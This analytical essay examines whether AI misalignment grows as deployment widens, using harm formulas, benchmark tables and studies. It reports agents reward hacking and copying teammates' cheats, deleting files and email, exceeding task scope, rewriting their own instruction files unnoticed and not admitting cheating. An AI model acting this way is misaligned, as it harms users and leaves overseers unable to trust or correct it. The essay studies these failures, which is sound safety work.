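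The rate fell fivefold and the total doubled. The developer can truthfully report that the assistant has improved, and a regulator who counts incidents can truthfully report that things are getting worse. In symbols,

total harm = N · u · m · h

where N is the number of decisions, u the share that nobody anticipated, m the share of those that the system mishandles, and h the average harm from each misaligned act. If each act cost $20 in the first year and $200 in the second, because the assistant could by then make payments, total harm rose from $10,000 a month to $200,000.

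The example keeps u at 1 per cent, but wider use may change it. An assistant used in new countries and new kinds of work will probably meet more surprises per decision. If u rose to 3 per cent, the second-year total would be 3,000. If the company learned from its early failures and cut u to 0.5 per cent, the total would be 500 again.

The number of misaligned acts also depends on how long a fault lasts. Suppose all the acts come from one fault, and one affected person in 100 reports it. On average, 100 acts happen before the first report, which takes six days at 500 acts a month and three days at 1,000. Wider use therefore reveals the fault sooner, but after the same number of acts. It also means that more acts happen on each day of the repair. A 15-day repair adds 250 acts in the first case and 500 in the second, for totals of 350 and 600. With a three-day repair, the totals would be 150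 and 200.

### Why the rate per decision might rise

Krentsel and colleagues argue that AI agents are more likely than human programmers to find omissions in the requirements, because they write and test new versions of a program orders of magnitude faster. Suppose one candidate program in 10,000 exploits an omission and still passes the tests. A programmer who tries ten candidates has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one. An agent that tries 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance, and if exploiting the omission also makes the program faster, the agent will prefer it. Experienced programmers also make up for gaps in the requirements with knowledge of their organisation that agents often lack.

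This argument is strongest when an agent makes many attempts against a fixed test, as with the key-value store, and weaker for an assistant that tries only once to book a table.

Training can also make a system worse in situations its developers did not anticipate. Lehman and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning usually assumes a system will run in the same world it trained in, and that this world will not change. Heavy training under that assumption rewards the system for relying on it. They compare this with the mortgage crisis of 2007, in which lenders used models that assumed defaults on risky loans could not become highly correlated, and optimised against those models as if they had contained the real risk.

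An average score can hide the effect. For example, an assistant might mishandle 0.1 per cent of anticipated decisions and 5 per cent of unanticipated ones. In a million decisions, with 1 per cent unanticipated, it would make 990 mistakes on anticipated decisions and 500 on unanticipated ones. Suppose more training on anticipated cases cuts the first rate to 0.01 per cent but raises the second to 8 per cent. The average score improves because total mistakes fall from 1,490 to 899, even though mistakes on unanticipated decisions rise from 500 to 800.

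Lehman and colleagues contrast training one policy on everything developers can think of with biological evolution, which keeps producing varied organisms and discards those that fail when something new happens. Zebra mussels, for instance, travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and thrived in waters they had not evolved for. Developers could imitate this by keeping many different solutions and testing them against later surprises. The comparison is suggestive, though evolution achieves its robustness by letting most lineages die out. Lehman and colleagues give reasons to expect brittleness but did not measure how often it occurs.

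Some newer results weaken their case. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, praised how well the model navigates new environments and how efficiently it learns to do so. Heavy training evidently does not stop a model from coping with this kind of novelty. But a game has a definite way to win, while in an open world the harder problem is often deciding what counts as success.

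### When agents copy one another

The rate per decision can also depend on how many agents work together. In *reward hacking*, an agent cheats on a task to pass an automated check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated.

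Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", but only 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. That is close to the share that cheated with no example, so a reviewer may undo much of the effect, if the two experiments are comparable. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

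In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with only 2 per cent of the others. As a rough illustration, if each cheat reached three agents that had not seen it and 44 per cent copied it, one cheat would lead to 1.3 more on average and cheating would keep spreading. If each cheat reached only two such agents, it would lead to 0.9 more and cheating would tend to die out. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal how cheating spreads between them.

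### When an assurance lapses

A low rate on the day of release may not last if the system keeps changing. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss *open-ended AI*, meaning systems that go on producing things that are new to an observer and from which the observer can still learn. Someone who stopped watching such a system would find its later outputs harder and harder to predict. Anyone who approves the system has to do so on the basis of what it has produced so far. They write the failure of such an approval as

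E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ′)] ≤ ε and E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ*)] > ε, where t < t′ < t*

Here Mₜ is what the observer knows at time t, A is something the system produces later, L measures how far A departs from human values, and ε is the largest departure the observer will accept. The output at time t′ is acceptable and the one at t* is not, so approving the system based on the first gives little assurance about the second. The formula defines this lapse but does not show that it must happen. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty alone does not imply a lapse, since a system could keep producing new things that are all harmless.

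Fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use, but Sheth and colleagues cite reports of similar behaviour in OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent. One user had told the agent to confirm before acting. When its working memory filled up, the agent shortened its record of the conversation, lost that instruction and began deleting the user's email. The user could not stop it remotely. In another case, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing the agent's own behaviour, and nobody noticed the change for two weeks.

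If an agent rewrites its own instructions every night, its count of actions without a failure has to restart every morning. At 200 actions a day, a day without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1.5 per cent, by the 3/n rule.

Two individual reports cannot establish how often agents lose track of requirements their users have stated, but they do show that it can happen.

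### Why the rate might fall

Stronger models often infer more of what people leave unsaid, as o3-mini did in Yang and colleagues' tests of incomplete prompts. But on AM-Bench, the models that led with complete instructions did worse than others when something was missing. Tests that look directly for improper actions provide better evidence about misalignment.

OpenAI tested how often models caused outcomes that the user did not intend, such as sharing a dashboard too broadly or deleting data. GPT-6 Astra caused them 89 per cent less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and 74.7 per cent less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If the reduction from Sol to Astra held in ordinary use, the total would fall unless people gave Astra more than about nine times as much work.

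OpenAI also built a test based on the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The test measures whether a model stays within its limits when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its limits in 48 per cent of cases when run without the released product's safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a kind of failure that OpenAI had just experienced and so could anticipate.

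The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra on a different security task. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reports that the model acted outside the scope of the task, in some cases despite instructions that explicitly denied it internet access. AISI cautions that the model might have behaved differently in a real setting, because its reasoning often included the possibility that its surroundings were simulated. Claude Mythos 5's reasoning also included this possibility before it published its harmful package on the real internet.

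The security company Gray Swan compares developers in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent was asked to free space in a shared file store. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report it.

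| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Within Anthropic's Opus line, the newer model cheated less than a third as often as the older one. Google's Gemini 4 models also cheated far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but that comparison is not like for like, because "Flash" is Google's name for its smaller, faster models. The margins of error are wide (the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent), but much too narrow to explain the difference between the top and the bottom of the table.

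Newer models do not necessarily cheat less. Over 475 runs of AISI's security tests, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 11.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. With that many runs, chance would typically produce a difference of about two percentage points between two models with the same underlying cheating rate, so there is no clear trend in these figures. The Decoder quotes AISI's view that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, "and not just raw capability". That would explain how the rate could stay level for three versions and then fall sharply in OpenAI's own test of the next one. It also means that a later model could cheat more if its developer trained it less carefully.

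All these tests are good evidence that developers can reduce the rate of known kinds of misbehaviour, but weaker evidence about m in the formula, because people designed the test situations.

### Longer tasks and larger totals

The number of decisions is almost certainly growing, partly because agents can take on longer tasks. METR measures this with a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long a skilled person would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It also reports that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a program can check.

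Suppose an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of a misaligned act at each decision. In a task with 100 decisions, the chance of at least one such act is 1 per cent. In a task with 10,000 decisions, it is 63 per cent. If the number of decisions in a typical task doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow roughly tenfold in a year. The rate per decision would then have to fall tenfold each year to keep the number of misaligned acts per task constant.

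Those growth figures could be too high, because people may give an agent tasks shorter than the longest it can manage, and a task that takes a person twice as long may not involve twice as many decisions. The trend seems solid, though. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

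METR's trend is also partly evidence against the view that misalignment grows as deployment widens. If the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour of work, doubling the length of task an agent can complete means halving that chance, so agents are becoming more reliable per hour about as fast as their tasks are becoming longer. However, METR counts only failures at the task, and an agent can complete a task while breaking an unwritten rule, as the agents in AM-Bench usually did when their instructions left out the limits.

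Progress is also slower on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR staff asked models to design new tests for AI systems and found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Noticing that a request leaves out something important probably depends more on this kind of judgement than on coding skill, so the length of the tasks agents are given may be growing faster than their ability to notice what is missing.

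Automation also raises the total by copying a single mistake. Krentsel and colleagues note that automatic deployment lets a program that has wrongly passed its tests reach many people quickly. For example, coding agents often call on software packages that do not exist. Attackers have learned to register the invented names, so the next agent to make the same mistake installs the attacker's package. But automatic updates also distribute repairs quickly, and a developer can correct every copy of a model at once, which no employer can do with staff. The total therefore depends heavily on whether people find the fault before it spreads.

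Wide use makes misalignment easier to find when the fault is visible, but helps little when it is hidden. OpenAI learned within three days that its April 2025 update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, and withdrew the update within the week. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident in its security tests, where hardly anyone outside the company could have seen what the model was doing.

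The total also depends on which models people choose. In Gray Swan's table, the best model cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and one of the two worst cheated in 50.9 per cent. If 90 per cent of tasks went to the first and 10 per cent to the second, the overall rate would be 5.8 per cent, and the second would account for almost nine-tenths of the cheating. If cheap models that cheat more spread faster than models that cheat less, the total could rise even while every developer's newest model improved.

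### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent that fails may make the same mistake every time or a different one on each run. The airline's refund model, which pays whenever it sees a cancellation code, is consistently wrong. An agent that guesses which branch "the old one" means might delete one branch today and another tomorrow. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how the balance between these two kinds of error changes as models grow and tasks get harder. They split error into two parts:

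error = bias² + variance

*Bias* measures how far a model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and *variance* measures how much its behaviour differs between attempts. Their main measure is *error-incoherence*, the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the mistakes are entirely consistent and 1 if they are entirely erratic.

In the simplest case, a model's code faces a single test and passes with probability p. Its average score is p and a perfect score is 1, so bias² is (1 − p)². The variance is p(1 − p). Together they add up to 1 − p, the failure rate. Incoherence, the share due to variance, is therefore p. A model that never passes the test has an incoherence of 0, while one that passes nine times in ten has an incoherence of 0.9. Higher incoherence can therefore mean that a model fails less often, so it does not measure how badly a model behaves.

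Hägele and colleagues usually ran each model at least 30 times on every question or task. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which are now old.

Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone could have explained this. To check, the researchers split each question's attempts at the median length. The longer attempts were still clearly more erratic, although they were right about as often as the shorter ones.

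The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. The researchers grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, and treated those it reasoned about longest as the hardest. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and improvement was fastest on the hardest questions. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent as models grew. On the hardest, they stayed as erratic or became more so, though that trend was noisy.

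Invented figures show how both can happen while performance improves:

| | Small model: bias² + variance | Large model: bias² + variance | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 0.04 + 0.06 | 0.02 + 0.01 | 60% → 33% |
| Hard questions | 0.40 + 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.10 | 33% → 50% |

The large model makes a third as much error as the small one on the hard questions. Its bias has fallen faster than its variance, so a larger share of its remaining error is erratic.

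Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern in a simpler setting, where they trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The larger models seemed to learn where to go before they learned to keep heading there over many steps.

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that future failures on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they do not think the training objectives were seriously wrong for those tasks. They divide bias further, into a model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. They worry that if the objective is badly specified, this second part will make up most of the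 error as more capable models eliminate the rest. Requirements in an open world are always incomplete to some degree, so this exception may cover many cases, including the store that kept no values, whose failure was not erratic.

The study does not settle whether misaligned acts become more frequent, either per decision or in total, because errors on science questions usually reflect a lack of ability, and erratic errors can make up a larger share even as both erratic and consistent errors become rarer. That share mainly affects the consequences of each failure and how people can correct it. If three independent attempts are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, a majority of them is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts reduced variance but left bias unchanged, so it does not help with a consistent fault. It is also impractical when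 an attempt deletes something. However, engineers can reproduce a consistent fault and repair it once, whereas an erratic one may not reappear when they look for it.

### Does each failure do more harm?

Evidence about harm is much scarcer than evidence about rates. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model rated 40.7 per cent of them as causing no real damage, 38.1 per cent as minor, 17.1 per cent as hard to put right and 3.4 per cent as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. At that 3.4 per cent rate, the worked example would have 17 severe acts a month in the first year and 34 in the second.

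Nobody has verified the complaints, and they are not a random sample of what goes wrong. People are more likely to post about losing a database than about losing a minute, which would make the share of severe cases too high. But people cannot post about harm they never discover, which could make that share too low.

The harm from each misaligned act could grow because such acts become rarer. An owner who has seen an assistant handle a thousand emails correctly may let it make payments, where its next mistake will do more harm. Companies can counter this by limiting what an agent can access. OpenAI lets organisations restrict GPT-6 Astra to approved websites and applications and require approval before consequential actions. It presents these controls as a way to start with a limited setup and expand, so they limit harm only while the organisation keeps them in place.

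Slow correction would also increase the harm from each fault, so a model could cheat less often than its predecessor and still do as much damage if each case took longer to find. One way to catch misbehaviour early is to read a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI reported that a trend in its results for GPT-6 Astra raised concerns about how well this will work as models become more capable. It concluded that developers also need methods that do not rely on that reasoning. Asking the model afterwards is no substitute, because in AISI's tests, models that had tried to cheat did not consistently admit it and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

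van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, think that developers of robots that keep learning should stop treating closer alignment as the only goal. Values change and people disagree about them, so some incidents will happen whatever the developers do, and even a closely aligned robot might learn something intolerable. The people who build a playground cannot prevent every fall, but they can keep the platforms low and the ground soft. By the same reasoning, van Lier and colleagues would accept the remaining risk only if it is limited and justified, and if people can revise their assessment of it later. A rise from 500 misaligned acts a month to 1,000 might pass that test if the assistant has put emails in the wrong folder, where their owner can find them. It would be much harder to justify if the assistant had sent the owner's money to strangers.
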